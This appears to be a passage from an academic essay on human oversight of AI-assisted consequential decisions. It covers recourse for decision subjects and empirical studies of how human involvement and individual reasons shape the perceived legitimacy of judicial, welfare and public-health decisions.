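In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses a system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to that professional's judgment has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper is mainly about life-shaping choices, such as a career, but it explicitly includes people assessed by judges, physicians and caseworkers.

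Ji also finds a limit in proposals for recourse, which tell people what they could change to get a better result. A defendant might learn that a permanent address would lower their risk score. This is useful to someone who can find one, but it gives the defendant no way to argue that having no address is a poor reason to jail a person.

Ji is right about who is owed a justification. The judge could be fully autonomous even if the defendant had no chance to speak. But a defendant's objection can change the outcome only if someone able and authorized to act on it is listening. A defendant may present the hospital letter, explain it well and still go to jail because the judge is afraid to depart from the score.

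An institution with a limited budget may have to choose between helping operators and helping decision subjects. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, and 100 of those claimants appeal, of whom 80 win. Free legal advice might triple the number of appeals and raise the corrections to 240. Giving caseworkers more time might prevent 400 of the wrongful refusals. Here, helping caseworkers is the better use of the money, particularly because ill or frightened claimants are often the least able to appeal, though advice could be better with different numbers. Appeals also let claimants challenge the rule as well as its application to them, a benefit that a count of corrections leaves out.

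### Whether a human in the loop looks legitimate

People subject to a decision usually know little about how an operator works, so their opinion may depend on whether they hear that a human was involved. Laux cites an online experiment by Aoki in which this assurance initially increased people's trust in an AI system. In another online experiment, 572 participants rated existing human decision-making in the EU as more democratic than decisions by AI or by politicians and AI together.

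Human involvement can also reduce perceived legitimacy. Researchers asked people about China's COVID-19 Health Code, which combined algorithmic risk ratings with officials' discretion. When respondents considered quarantine decisions in cases where they were confident they posed no risk, they were less likely to call a decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if the system had decided alone. This held after the researchers accounted for trust in government. Perhaps respondents expected software to make blind mistakes but thought an official should have known better. They may also have suspected officials of being arbitrary.

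Reasons seem to matter more consistently than whether a human is involved. In an experiment with 4,250 participants on refugee relocation, daycare places and university admissions, giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. Sufficiently individual reasons removed most of the advantage human decisions otherwise had. This fits the view that people want an answer about their own case. The finding also gives institutions an incentive to write letters that sound individual, because participants judged the reasons they read and could not check whether those reasons had led to the decision.

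People's judgment of an arrangement also depends on what they know about it. In a survey experiment on tax, welfare and law enforcement, telling people about efficiency gains from AI increased their trust but made them feel that citizens had less control. Emphasising structural risks, such as losing the ability to challenge decisions, sharply reduced both trust and the sense of control. A government that advertises only faster decisions can therefore expect more approval than it would get if citizens also knew the risks.

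Telling people that a human is involved misleads them when that human cannot do the job. Laux warns that trust in ineffective oversight is misplaced and may harm the people who rely on it. A defendant who is told that a judge reviews every score still doesn't know whether the judge has the competence and authority to depart from a score.

Distrust can be equally mistaken. Some officials in the Health Code system may have corrected the software's errors, and respondents who disliked their involvement could not have known this. Stone and Mittelstadt still think measuring public beliefs is useful, because institutions that need support may change their behaviour when they lose it. Such measurements would be more informative if researchers told participants how many wrong recommendations the human reviewers catch, and then asked whether the arrangement was acceptable.
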